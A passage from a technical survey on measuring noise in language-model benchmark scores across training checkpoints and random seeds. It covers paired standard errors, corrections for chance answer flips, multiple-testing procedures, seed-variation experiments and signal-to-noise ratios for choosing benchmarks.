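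All of these calculations assume that questions are independent. Reading tests often ask several questions about one passage, and a checkpoint that misreads the passage may get them all wrong. In Miller's measurements, allowing for this tripled the standard error of a score on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions on 588 passages. The standard error nearly doubled for MGSM, a set of 250 school mathematics problems, each in several languages. For a change score, one can add up the gains and losses within each passage or problem and calculate the standard error from those totals.

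### What the paired error leaves out

The paired standard error treats the weights of both checkpoints as fixed, so it helps predict whether the same two checkpoints would differ in the same direction on new questions. It can't show whether a run with another seed would produce the gain, or whether the gain would still be there 1,000 steps later.

A plotted trajectory has the opposite weakness. Wang points out that the curve shows none of the uncertainty that comes from the choice of questions, because every checkpoint answers the same ones. A benchmark that happens to contain many questions suited to one training recipe would favour that recipe throughout the run, and the recipe's trajectory could still look smooth.

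Variation between training seeds can be larger or smaller than the paired standard error allows for. Wang compared models that differed only in their training seed. If seeds mattered no more than the paired error allows for, about 5% of the pairs should have differed significantly at the 5% level. The share was higher on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, and lower on HellaSwag. A gain of 2.5 paired standard errors is therefore good evidence about the two checkpoints, but its strength as evidence about the training recipe depends on the benchmark.

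When a model samples its answers, randomness in the sampling causes additional flips. The paired error includes this sampling noise, which evaluators can reduce by averaging several answers per item. In Miller's example, where the items' success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, averaging two answers per item cuts the variance of a score by a third, and averaging four cuts it by half. The reduction can't exceed two thirds, however many answers are averaged, because the remaining variance comes from the choice of items. Scoring by the probabilities of the options involves no sampling, so repeating the test doesn't reduce the error.

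Averaging each item's results over neighbouring checkpoints can have a similar benefit. Wang compared two reinforcement-learning runs that started from the same checkpoint, using 500 software-repair tasks. The difference between the runs was 1.7 standard errors with one attempt per task, and 3.5 after averaging each task's results over five consecutive checkpoints. However, the comparison then applies to a stretch of training instead of a single checkpoint.

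### Flips caused by guessing

A model that is only guessing still gets some multiple-choice questions right. Its lucky guesses differ between checkpoints, so some answers change from wrong to right and others from right to wrong. Harmon and colleagues, in a study of forgetting after post-training, devised a correction for these chance changes that needs only the two checkpoints' accuracies and the number of answer options.

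It rests on two assumptions. When a model does not know an answer, it guesses evenly among the k options, and its guesses before and after training are independent. An even guesser is wrong k − 1 times for every lucky hit, so the wrong answers reveal how many of the right ones were luck. If a is the earlier accuracy, the lucky share is (1 − a) ÷ (k − 1). A score of 40% on a four-option test means 60% wrong, hence 20% lucky and 20% known. A lucky answer becomes a loss if the later checkpoint gets the item wrong. If d is the later accuracy, the expected share of such flips is

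chance flips in each direction = (1 − a) × (1 − d) ÷ (k − 1)

The formula for chance gains is the same. Harmon and colleagues subtract the share due to chance from the observed losses and gains, and set negative results to zero. If accuracy falls from 80% to 70% on a four-option test and no items are gained, raw forgetting is 10% and chance accounts for 2 points, leaving 8%. (The paper's text gives about 6%, but its formula gives 8%.) The model could have forgotten at most the share it knew at the start, about 73%, which equals its chance-normalised accuracy.

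Neighbouring pre-training checkpoints can easily violate the independence assumption, because checkpoints with similar weights share many guesses. If the 1,165-item benchmark has four options per item, the formula predicts chance flips on 11.5% of items in each direction, or about 134 items. Only 90 items flipped from wrong to right and 60 from right to wrong. Both corrected figures therefore become zero, which implies no learning or forgetting, although accuracy rose by 2.6 points. In the extreme case, where one checkpoint is scored twice by its option probabilities, the formula predicts flips on 12% of items in each direction, but none occur because the same weights give the same guesses.

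Uneven guessing can cause the opposite error. Suppose a model with no relevant knowledge always answers B at one checkpoint and always C at the next, while the correct answers are spread evenly over four letters. It scores 25% both times but never gets the same item right twice, so 25% of items change from right to wrong and another 25% from wrong to right. Of the 25% that change from right to wrong, the formula attributes 19 points to chance and counts the other 6 as forgotten knowledge, which the model never had.

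The correction is more plausible for models that sample their answers and have trained a lot between tests, as in Harmon and colleagues' study. They caution that even then, a loss measured with the correction does not necessarily mean the model has lost knowledge. Some of the models they examined had continued pre-training on program code, and these would answer a general question and then go on to write code, which made the answer hard to extract.

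Guessing has an even larger effect on measures that pool many checkpoints. In *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) saved eight checkpoints during fine-tuning and counted the items that at least one checkpoint got right but the last one got wrong. These items made up between 6.4% and 56.1% of a benchmark. The highest figure came from GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options. The final checkpoint scored 25.3% on it, about chance level. A model guessing independently at eight checkpoints would be right at least once on 90% of such items and right at the last checkpoint on 25%, so 65% of the items would be counted. The 56.1% is therefore weak evidence of lost reasoning ability. Results on MATH-500 are more informative because the model has to produce the answer itself. The share there was between 6.4% and 29.8%.

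Across 191 combinations of model, data and training settings, *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* finds a correlation of 0.68 between the rate at which models gained items and the rate at which they lost them, and concludes that acquisition and forgetting are one process seen on two sets of items. Random guessing may also contribute to this correlation, because it adds about equally to both counts.

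### Testing many items at once

To find out which items a model has learned or lost, researchers need to measure each one repeatedly. A single right answer followed by a single wrong one could mean that the model has lost the item, or that it gets the item right half the time. *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain* (2026) shows why repetition helps. If a model once solved an item in 16 out of 16 attempts and now solves it in 12, its performance on that item has declined, but a single attempt would most likely still be correct.

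Comparing repeated attempts on every question means running thousands of statistical tests, and some will look significant by chance. Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) dealt with this problem in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*. They trained models to judge whether they could solve a task, then checked whether the training had changed what the models could solve. Each model attempted 490 mathematics and 722 programming problems 32 times before the training and 32 times after it. Two model sizes and two versions of the training gave 4,848 comparisons. For each comparison they used Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability (p-value) of a difference at least this large between the two success counts if the true success rate had stayed the same. The study examined post-training, but the same method suits pre-training checkpoints that sample their answers.

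At the usual 5% threshold, up to about 242 of the 4,848 comparisons would be expected to look significant even if nothing had changed. The researchers therefore applied the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false discoveries among the reported changes. It ranks the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest rank i for which

p-value at rank i ≤ 0.05 × i ÷ m

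It then accepts that result and all those ranked above it. Yang and colleagues found 32 changes, all in programming. One or two of these may well be false positives.

Some of the other 4,816 comparisons may also reflect real changes. To be among the 32, a result needed a p-value of about 0.0003 or less. An item that went from 8 successes in 32 attempts to 24 would pass (p = 0.00013), but one that went from 9 to 23 would not (p = 0.001). The test can therefore detect a problem that a model has almost completely learned or lost, but it misses most moderate changes.

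Yang and colleagues also calculated how many flips to expect from an unchanged model. They labelled a problem solvable if at least one of five attempts succeeded. A problem with a 10% success rate per attempt gets that label 41% of the time, so two rounds of testing give it different labels nearly half the time. Sampling alone would change 5.4% of the labels, averaged over all eight combinations of model, training and subject. In fact 4.5% changed, so the flips are not evidence of a general shift in what the models could solve.

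When answers come from option probabilities, repeated attempts are identical, so repeated measurements have to come from several training runs. Zhong and colleagues pre-trained ten models of each size with different seeds and measured how often each size got each item right. As a baseline for their own method, they applied Fisher's test with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which showed that their largest models were worse than their smallest on at least 1.9% of items. With only two seeds per size, the test detected no such items, because even an item that both small models got right and both large models got wrong has a one-sided p-value of 1 in 6. For a pair of sizes closer together, it detected none even with ten seeds per size.

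Their own method estimates the share of items that got worse without identifying them. On 4.2% of items, the success rate of the largest model was at least 40 percentage points below that of the smallest. To see how often chance would produce such a difference, they formed two groups, each with half of the small models and half of the large ones. The groups differed by that much in the same direction on only 0.35% of items. Subtracting this from 4.2% leaves at least 3.9% of items on which the largest model was truly worse, twice the share from the standard procedure. The same calculation could compare an earlier checkpoint with a later one if the training run were repeated with several seeds.

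A similar problem arises when researchers compare many checkpoints on a whole benchmark. Twenty checkpoints form 190 pairs, and even if nothing changed, an average of nine or ten would differ significantly at the 5% level. *evalci* (2026) describes a model-comparison library that applies its correction to every pair, including those a user might not have thought worth reporting. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) sets out a single test for whether any of several models differ on the same questions. With two models, it is equivalent to the paired comparison above.

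### Items whose likelihood varies from year to year

Sorting items into groups before looking at their trajectories greatly reduces the number of tests. Su and colleagues, who found that items with more variable likelihoods ended up with higher accuracy, did this to study whether models learn some kinds of knowledge later than others. Counting how often a fact occurs in the training text is difficult because the same fact can be worded in many ways, so they used the eight 4-billion-weight models trained with the same recipe on web pages from different years (2017 to 2024). For each of the 16,239 items, they calculated the average negative log probability per token that each model gave to the question followed by its correct answer. Each item's score is the standard deviation of its eight values divided by their mean.

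The researchers tested checkpoints of six models from the Pythia, OLMo, TinyLlama and SmolLM3 families. Because longer texts tend to vary less, the researchers sorted each benchmark's items into ten bands by length, then divided each band into thirds with low, medium and high variation. For example, an item about how to rinse soap off clean dishes has low variation, and one about when a meteoroid becomes a meteorite has high variation.

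The low-variation and high-variation items started with similar accuracy. At the earliest Pythia and OLMo checkpoints, after 0.5 billion and 2 billion tokens respectively, the high-variation items scored 0.8 points lower in chance-normalised accuracy, and they scored lower in 13 of 24 model-benchmark pairs. Their final accuracy was 7.3 points higher on average, with the gap ranging from 1.7 points on WinoGrande to 16.1 on PIQA, a test of everyday practical knowledge.

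Part of this lead exists because the high-variation items were slightly easier. The researchers therefore regrouped the items by the variation that difficulty could not explain, and also tried other ways of measuring variation:

| How the items were grouped | Settings in which the high group finished ahead | Average lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Variation across years | 34 of 36 | 7.3 |
| The same, adjusted for average log probability | 26 of 36 | 3.7 |
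| The same, also adjusted for how well the yearly models answered the item | 22 of 36 | 1.4 |
| Variation of the question without its answer | 26 of 36 | 2.1 |
| Variation of the correct answer minus that of the strongest wrong answer | 36 of 36 | 12.3 |
| Standard deviation not divided by the mean | 8 of 36 | −2.6 |

With both adjustments, the lead shrinks to 1.4 points and is positive in 22 of 36 settings. If the settings were independent, chance alone would produce a result at least this lopsided in the same direction about one time in eight, but they share items and models. The full adjustment may also remove some of the real effect, because how well the yearly models answer an item depends partly on what web text teaches. The evidence is stronger for tests of knowledge. After the first adjustment, the lead on MMLU and the two ARC science tests was 6.9 points and positive in all 18 settings,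 while the lead on the other three benchmarks averaged 0.5 points.

The last row shows that the result depends on the formula. Without division by the mean, the measure mostly selects hard items, and the result reverses.

Each setting contains a single training run, so the study cannot show how much the leads would vary with another seed. The paired standard error does not apply to a lead, because the two groups contain different items. The standard error of a lead is about 2.2 points when raw accuracy is near 50% and each group has 1,000 items, the most that any benchmark provided. After chance normalisation on a four-option test, it is about 3 points. A lead of 1.4 points would therefore be too small to distinguish from sampling noise in any one setting.

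The evidence that high-variation items improve faster late in training is even weaker, because the difference in slopes was not significant across the four model families, and models within a family are too similar to count as independent confirmation. Su and colleagues also compared variation with how often the answer's word sequences appear in a sample of the training text, a more direct measure, for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model. Low frequency was the best predictor of how much the model's preference for the correct answer changed between 83 billion and 2.5 trillion tokens, but it explained only about 2% of the differences between items, and variation across years added about 0.1%.

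## Experiments that repeat the same training run

The most direct way to find out how much of a trajectory is luck is to train the model again with a new seed. The recipe, the benchmark and the prompts stay the same, so a difference between the two trajectories comes from the initial weights, the order of the data, or both. If n runs score x₁ to xₙ at the same point in training, the seed standard deviation is

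√(sum of (xᵢ − mean)² ÷ (n − 1))

Calculating the spread between runs at every checkpoint gives a band around the average trajectory. Unlike standard errors based on single items, this spread does not depend on the assumption that questions are independent. If a new seed changes fifty related answers at once, the spread includes the effect of that change.

Researchers who skip this step can waste a lot of work. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned models to reason in Greek, saw almost no change in accuracy, and built five more training sets to fix it. Then they retrained one configuration with new seeds and nothing else changed. The three runs scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%, a range wider than any difference between recipes that they had been trying to explain. Noise in fine-tuning says little about noise in pre-training, but their formula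 for the number of runs applies to both. To have a 90% chance of detecting a true difference Δ between two recipes at the 5% level, when the seed standard deviation is σ, a researcher needs about

runs of each recipe = 2 × (3.24 × σ ÷ Δ)²

With their standard deviation of 4.4 points, detecting a 6.3-point difference between two recipes takes about 11 runs of each, and detecting a 3.2-point difference takes about 40.

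Few developers can afford to repeat a large pre-training run many times, so they train small models many times or larger ones very few times. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a short warm-up on artificial symbol sequences helps models of up to 7 billion weights. Only two configurations were repeated, both with 3 billion weights, using three seeds. Every other result, including all those at 7 billion, comes from a single run.

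They partly made up for not running more seeds by looking for the same effect under many conditions. The warm-up beat a control run in 10 of 12 combinations of model size and training data, which is decent evidence that it helps in general, though the gain in any one combination is uncertain. They also called a gain stable if its average over the second half of training exceeded its standard deviation across those checkpoints, but a run that was ahead by luck throughout would also pass that test.

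### Ten runs of a 7-billion-parameter model

Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) made an early measurement at a larger scale in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*. They trained ten models with the Llama 2 7B architecture on 210 billion tokens each and saved 21 checkpoints per run. All ten runs used the same data in the same order and differed only in their initial weights. With the same computation, they could have trained one model on 2.1 trillion tokens.

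They calculated the standard deviation across the ten runs at each checkpoint, then averaged it over the 21 checkpoints. For comparison, they calculated the usual 95% interval for each checkpoint's score, which extends 1.96 standard errors either side. The last column below is 2.8 times the seed standard deviation. Two single runs of the same recipe should differ by more than this about one time in twenty.

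| Benchmark | Items | Mean final score (%) | Seed standard deviation (points) | 95% interval (± points) | Gap between two runs (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 70.1 | 0.21 | 0.93 | 0.6 |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 1,165 | 39.7 | 0.80 | 2.74 | 2.2 |
| HumanEval (programming problems) | 164 | 11.9 | 1.11 | 3.98 | 3.1 |
| COPA (plausible causes and effects) | 100 | 78.8 | 2.15 | 8.30 | 6.0 |

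The interval estimates how much the same model's score would vary on other questions of the same kind, and a single run is enough to calculate it. Several runs are needed to calculate the seed standard deviation, which estimates how much scores on the same questions would vary between models trained with the same recipe. A developer choosing between two data mixtures on a fixed benchmark needs the seed standard deviation. A one-point lead on ARC-Challenge could easily be luck, and by the formula above, detecting a true difference of that size would take about 14 runs of each mixture. On HellaSwag, four runs of each would be enough to detect half a point. To claim that one mixture gives better results on this kind of question in general, the developer would have to allow for both kinds of variation.

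Madaan and colleagues note that the seed standard deviation is generally well below the 95% interval. Part of that difference arises because the interval extends 1.96 standard errors, while the seed figure is a single standard deviation. Dividing the interval by 1.96 makes the two comparable. On HellaSwag, the seed standard deviation is then 0.21 points and the standard error is 0.47, so seeds still matter less than the choice of questions. The seed standard deviation is the larger of the two on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks (0.87 against 0.55), and on MMLU in letter format (0.57 against 0.37).

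That reversal suggests that a new seed tends to push many answers in the same direction. If it affected each item separately, the spread between runs could not exceed the standard error, which treats every answer as an independent draw. On MMLU, where the models were still near chance after 210 billion tokens, one possible cause is that the model from each run tends to choose a different letter and the right answers are not spread evenly over the letters.

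The spread stayed roughly constant as scores rose, and Madaan and colleagues suggest that their estimates may therefore hold for longer training. At the final checkpoint, the standard deviation did differ from the average on some benchmarks, at 1.75 points on HumanEval and 0.12 on HellaSwag. These differences are weak evidence of a trend, because ten runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation. If scores follow a normal distribution, the 95% interval runs from about 0.7 to 1.8 times the estimate. All ten runs also used the same data order, so they do not measure how much noise a different order adds. This matters to developers who change the data, since doing so also changes its order.

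### Fifty runs of smaller models

Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) varied both the initial weights and the data order in *PolyPythias*. They added nine runs to the original Pythia run at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, for a total of 50 runs. Both factors changed together, so the experiment measures only their combined effect. All the checkpoints are public, unlike those of the ten 7B runs.

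The runs followed a similar course. Accuracy started to rise around step 1,000, or about 2 billion tokens, and improved most between then and step 10,000. Simple classifiers trained on the models' internal representations, for example to identify parts of speech, improved over the same period. Between steps 10,000 and 100,000, accuracy fell at every size except the largest, with the biggest drops in the smallest models. The researchers link this to earlier work on "saturation", in which a small model's internal representations have too few dimensions for its output layer. The drop appears in the median of ten runs at four sizes, so it is less likely to be chance than a drop in a single run.

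To compare the runs, van der Wal and colleagues fitted a statistical model that sorts checkpoints into five states according to properties of the weights, such as their overall size. In the 160-million-weight models, the last change of state came at about step 100,000, give or take 1,600 steps. The 410-million-weight models were less consistent, with the third change of state coming at about step 73,000, give or take 21,000, even with the two worst runs excluded.

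Those two runs, seeds 3 and 4, were the only outliers among the 50. The researchers defined outliers as runs with final scores more than two standard deviations from the average for that model size, on the four tasks where all the models did better than chance. The two outliers were also the only runs with spikes in their training loss. Their weights departed from the usual sequence of states long before their scores fell, which might suggest a way to stop bad runs early. However, the researchers needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps to predict a run's final performance reliably.

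The standard deviation across the ten runs summarizes this variation poorly. Eight runs were similar and two went wrong, so it overstates the typical difference between successful runs and understates how much worse a failed run is. Ten runs are also too few to establish how common such failures are. With two failures in ten, the 95% interval for the failure rate is roughly 3% to 56%. If the true rate were one in five, a developer who trained three models would have about an even chance of seeing no failures.

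### Similar accuracy, different answers

Like two checkpoints of one run, two runs with similar accuracy can disagree on many items. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for matches that would occur by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means identical answers, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Suppose that two models each choose the four options equally often. Independent answers would match on 25% of items, so a kappa of 0.5 means that they actually match on 62.5%. Both could have an accuracy of 60%:

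| Result on an item | Share of items |
|---|---|
| Both right | 48% |
| Only the first model right | 12% |
| Only the second model right | 12% |
| Both wrong, same answer | 14.5% |
| Both wrong, different answers | 13.5% |

In this example, the accuracies are equal although nearly a quarter of the items separate the models.

The researchers compared every run with seed 0 of the same size. On ARC-Easy and SciQ, two sets of science questions, kappa peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000, and stayed there until the end. The peak came before the models had learned much, and the researchers think it occurred because all the runs default to the same wrong answers at first. Meanwhile, each run's answers became more consistent with its own final answers, but not with those of the other runs. The step at which a model learns a particular item may therefore differ between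 seeds, even if their benchmark trajectories look the same.

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared full probability distributions instead of chosen answers. They used five of the PolyPythias seeds and measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between pairs of runs. If p and q are the probabilities that two models give each possible next token, the divergence is

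sum over all tokens of p × log(p ÷ q)

The measure is zero when the distributions are identical. The runs changed little relative to one another until about step 16. They then grew more alike until step 256, while they were learning how common each word is. Between steps 256 and 2,000, when the models began to use context, the runs diverged sharply. After that, runs of the larger models slowly became more alike again, but runs of the smallest ended about as far apart as they had begun. Prediction error fell throughout, even while the runs were growing less alike.

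The divergence was greater for rare words than for common ones, and for nouns and verbs than for words such as "the" and "of". Benchmarks of factual knowledge may therefore depend more on the seed than tests of basic grammar do, although Fehlauer and colleagues did not test that directly.

### Whether sudden jumps come at the same step

A single training run can't show whether a sharp rise in a capability would occur at the same point in other runs. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this with ten seeds at each of the five PolyPythias sizes. In one task, the prompt listed the numbers from 1 to 9 and then repeated them up to 8, and the model had to continue with 9. For each run, they looked for the first checkpoint at which the correct token was the most probable.

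All ten runs at 160 million and 410 million weights learned the task, though at widely different steps, while some smaller models never learned it. Larger models learned it earlier on average, and three other tasks showed the same pattern. The probability of the right token also jumped between neighbouring checkpoints, so scoring answers as right or wrong does not fully explain the sudden improvement.

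The jump also corresponded to a change in the model's attention heads, the components that determine which earlier tokens it draws on. When Baherwani and colleagues copied the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the checkpoint after the jump into the one before it, they recovered most of the improvement. Their main results use one prompt per task, because performance on different prompts for the same task jumped at different steps, even within a single run. The score on a benchmark with many items would therefore tend to rise more smoothly than the score on any one item.

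The timing of other changes varies much less between seeds. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, studied induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and help the model repeat what followed it. They trained small models with three seeds for each of six combinations of batch size and text length. The average onset ranged from about step 810 to step 20,300 across combinations, but the standard deviation between seeds with the same combination was only about 2% to 16% of the step count. They estimated each onset by fitting lines to scores from widely spaced checkpoints, so the smallest of these percentages may overstate the precision.

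Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, found similar regularity in heads that attend to the previous token. Across nine seeds at four Pythia sizes, these heads appeared between steps 512 and 2,000. A curve based only on the training step accounted for 95% of the variation in how strongly the best head attended to the previous token. The head's location in the network varied much more. Pythia's checkpoints have a gap just before step 1,000, which would hide small differences in timing.

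These results are compatible with the scattered jumps. Attending to the previous token and repeating earlier patterns help with almost any text, while the numbered list tests whether a model uses such mechanisms in one situation. Aoyama and colleagues, like Trott, also averaged over many tokens, which hides differences between individual prompts. The timing of a jump in a general mechanism may therefore be reproducible even if the timing of a correct answer to one question varies between runs.

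Averaging over seeds can make sudden learning look gradual. If ten runs each jump from 25% to 75%, the first at step 10,000, the second at step 20,000, and so on, their average score rises by 5 points every 10,000 steps. At step 50,000 the average is 50%, although every run scores either 25% or 75%.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found such split results in real models, although they varied model size and training data instead of following checkpoints. They reset part of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a pre-trained model with half a billion weights, in 80 random ways and continued training each version on news text mixed with MMLU questions. When 10% of the data came from MMLU, one group of models scored near zero because they had not learned the answer format, while the other scored 25% or more. With over 20% MMLU data, all 80 models scored around or above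 25%. The loss, a continuous measure, also showed two groups, so the scoring threshold did not cause the split. When results split like this, the share of runs that succeeded is more informative than the mean alone.

### Small models, few seeds and frontier runs

The PolyPythias models are far smaller than current frontier models, and all of them performed at chance on four of the eight tasks used to measure accuracy. Seed variation on those four tasks doesn't indicate when a stronger model would learn them. The ten 7B runs are closer to frontier size, but their data order was fixed and training stopped at 210 billion tokens.

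Extrapolating from the smaller models is also difficult because the evidence conflicts. Larger models learned the tasks in Baherwani and colleagues' study more reliably, and their predictions became more alike late in training, which would suggest that seeds matter less at frontier scale. But the only loss spikes among the 50 PolyPythias runs occurred at the largest model size, where the changes of state were also least regular.

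A few seeds give only a rough estimate of even the ordinary spread between runs. With three runs, the 95% interval for the seed standard deviation extends from about half the estimate to more than six times it. If three runs had a standard deviation of 0.25 points, for example, the true value could be as high as 1.6 points, which exceeds the average benefit of 1.3 points that Yamaguchi and colleagues report for their warm-up at 3 billion weights. Three successful runs are also weak evidence against rare failures, since a recipe that fails half the time would still succeed in all three runs one time in eight.

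A frontier run may also be hard to repeat with only the seed changed, as these experiments require. The K2 engineers went back to an earlier checkpoint 40 times while training their largest model. A second run with a new seed would probably have problems at different points and need different interventions, so the difference between the two runs would reflect the engineers' decisions as well as the seed.

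## Fluctuation between neighbouring checkpoints of one run

Late in training, neighbouring checkpoints have processed almost the same amount of text, so much of the difference between their scores is noise. A developer who cannot afford to repeat a training run can therefore use these checkpoints to estimate the noise. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) report in *Signal and Noise* that accuracy on ARC-Challenge varied over a range of 1.7 points, or about 20 questions, across the last 30 checkpoints of a model with 1 billion weights. If the noise is independent and normally distributed, that range implies a standard deviation of about 0.4 points. The measured scores of two checkpoints with the same true score would then differ by more than 1.2 points about one time in twenty.

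### Noise, signal and their ratio

Heineman and colleagues calculate noise from the scores m₁ to mₙ of a run's last n checkpoints. They divide the standard deviation by the mean score m̄:

noise = √(sum of (mᵢ − m̄)² ÷ (n − 1)) ÷ m̄

A benchmark with little noise is still useless for choosing between models if they all get the same score. The researchers therefore also measure signal, which is the spread of final scores among models trained with similar amounts of computation:

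signal = (highest score − lowest score) ÷ mean score of the models

signal-to-noise ratio = signal ÷ noise

Suppose that 25 models score between 36% and 44%, with a mean of 40%. The late checkpoints of one run also average 40%, with a standard deviation of 0.4 points. The signal is the range divided by the mean, or 0.2, and the noise is the standard deviation divided by the mean, or 0.01. Their ratio is 20, which is still too low to rank all 25 models reliably. If the models' true scores are evenly spaced, neighbours in the ranking are a third of a point apart, and comparing one checkpoint of each would put them in the wrong order 28% of the time.

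Two benchmarks with nearly the same signal can differ in noise. Among the small models in the study, the signal was 0.056 on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, and 0.054 on MMLU. The noise was 0.010 on CommonsenseQA and 0.004 on MMLU, so their signal-to-noise ratios were about 6 and 14.

The noise formula counts lasting improvement as noise when scores are still rising. A steady climb of 2 points over 30 checkpoints has a standard deviation of 0.6 points even without any fluctuation. Using successive differences avoids most of this problem. If the noise is independent, half the mean squared difference between neighbouring scores estimates its variance, and a slow trend adds very little to this estimate.

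A few checkpoints also give only a rough estimate of the noise. Heineman and colleagues took 30 late checkpoints of a 7-billion-parameter model and calculated the noise from random subsets. With five checkpoints, the estimate usually came within 20% of the value from all 30 less than half the time. With 20, it did so at least 95% of the time on most benchmarks. This overstates the accuracy of 20 checkpoints, because any 20 of the 30 make up most of the full set. An estimate from 20 new checkpoints with independent, normally distributed noise would come within 20% of the true value about 78% of the time. On MMLU, even 20 of the 30 were often not enough to come within 20% of the value from the full set. The pattern of errors there fits a single bad checkpoint, with the estimate depending on whether the subset includes it.

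### Late fluctuation as a substitute for repeated runs

To test whether a single run is enough to estimate how noisy a benchmark is in general, Heineman and colleagues trained 20 more models with 1 billion weights each, using about 23,000 GPU hours. Ten differed only in their initial weights and ten only in the order of the data. The researchers averaged each run's scores over its last 20 checkpoints, which removes most of the short-term fluctuation, and then calculated the spread of these averages across runs.

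When a benchmark's scores fluctuated more between late checkpoints, they also varied more between runs. Late-checkpoint noise accounted for 82% of the differences between benchmarks in noise from initial weights (R² = 0.82), 86% in noise from data order, and 95% in fluctuation over the whole of training. The researchers concluded that noise between the last few checkpoints, which require no extra training, is a reasonable guide to the other kinds of noise.

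These correlations support a ranking of benchmarks from least to most noisy, but they do not show that two kinds of noise are equally large. Seed noise could be three times the late-checkpoint noise on every benchmark, and R² would still be 1. Part of the correlation may also arise because the researchers divided all the standard deviations by the mean score, which tends to make a benchmark with very low scores look noisy on every measure.

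The method also cannot detect a lasting advantage that a run gets by chance. If a run's initial weights put it a point ahead for the whole of training, its late checkpoints all share that advantage, so the fluctuation between them does not reveal it. Smooth late scores in one run also would not rule out the rare failures that van der Wal and colleagues found in two of their 50 Pythia runs.

### Whether the ratio predicts good decisions

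Heineman and colleagues studied which benchmarks are useful for choosing training data. They used models from DataDecide, an earlier project that trained models of several sizes on 25 text collections. For each pair of collections, the small-scale decision is correct if the collection that produces the better small model also produces the better 1-billion-weight model. Decision accuracy is the share of the 300 pairs for which the decision is correct, and guessing would give 50%.

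Heineman and colleagues found that the signal-to-noise ratio of the small models explained 63% of the variation in decision accuracy across benchmarks (R² = 0.63), while neither signal nor noise alone explained it. The table gives the ratio for models with 1 billion weights, and the decision accuracy when models with 150 million weights are used to predict how those larger models rank.

| Benchmark | Signal-to-noise ratio | Decision accuracy (%) |
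|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 27.9 | 68.3 |
| ARC-Easy | 21.0 | 93.0 |
| HellaSwag | 11.8 | 74.3 |
| MMLU | 9.8 | 89.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | 6.6 | 83.3 |
| SocialIQA (social situations) | 5.5 | 55.0 |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 1.5 | 47.7 |
| GSM8K | 1.2 | 46.0 |

The two benchmarks with the lowest ratios here have decision accuracy no better than chance. A high ratio is less conclusive. TriviaQA has the highest ratio in the table but a decision accuracy of only 68%, possibly because the ratio comes from the larger models and the smallest ones can answer few of the questions. A low-noise benchmark can also rank small models reliably, but in an order that changes with scale.

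The researchers may have overstated the link, because they compared more than 20 measures of spread and kept the one that best predicted decision accuracy. The effect is probably small, since the standard deviation of the models' scores did almost exactly as well as the range (both had an R² of about 0.57). Measures of how evenly the scores fill the scale did much worse.

Noise also matters when developers use a series of small models to predict a large model's score. For a 13-billion-parameter model, noise in its last 30 checkpoints accounted for 43% of the variation between tasks in the size of the prediction error. Some prediction error is unavoidable, because if a model's score fluctuates by a point from one checkpoint to the next, even a perfect prediction of its average will often miss the final score by about that much.

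A benchmark's ratio changes with model size. HellaSwag's falls from 39.8 at 1.5 billion weights to 8.2 at 32 billion, mainly because the larger models' scores are closer together. On a set of 500 competition mathematics problems, the ratio rises from 0.9 at 1.5 billion weights to about 4.4 at 7 billion. For these larger sizes, Heineman and colleagues measured signal from other developers' models, sometimes as few as eight. The range of scores tends to widen with the number of models, so these ratios are not directly comparable with those from the 25 text collections.

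Adding more questions does not always help. Noise was lower on a 300-item sample of ARC-Easy than on the full AutoBencher set, which has about 30,000 questions written by a language model. Using only the 16 MMLU subjects with the highest ratios improved decision accuracy by 2.6 percentage points over using all 57. The researchers suggest that a low ratio may point to poor questions, but the evidence for this is weak. Other researchers had found errors in at least 5% of items in 20 MMLU subjects, and ten of these were among the 20 subjects with the lowest ratios. About seven would be expected by chance, and ten or more would occur by chance about one time in 13.

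### Mean divided by standard deviation

Some papers use the same name for a very different ratio. Madaan and colleagues trained ten 7-billion-parameter models and divided their mean score by the standard deviation between seeds. This ratio was 52 on MMLU, even though the models scored at chance, because their scores varied little between seeds.

When researchers calculate this ratio across the checkpoints of one run, it can be lower for a score that improves than for one that doesn't. If a score rises evenly from 25% to 45% over 21 checkpoints, its mean is 35% and its standard deviation is 6.2 points, so the ratio is 5.6. If a score stays around 25% and fluctuates randomly with a standard deviation of half a point, the ratio is 50.

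Fatimah, Corrêa and colleagues (2026), in *Raising Bars, Not Parameters*, used the signal-to-noise ratio to help choose benchmarks for LilMoo, a Hindi model with 0.6 billion weights. They also looked at the average change between successive checkpoints and the rank correlation between score and training step. They kept MMLU partly because of its strong signal-to-noise ratio, although the model's score stayed less than 5 points above chance and they described its trajectory as erratic. The rank correlation is a better reason for keeping a benchmark, since random fluctuation around chance would usually give a value near zero.

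### Averaging the scores of several checkpoints

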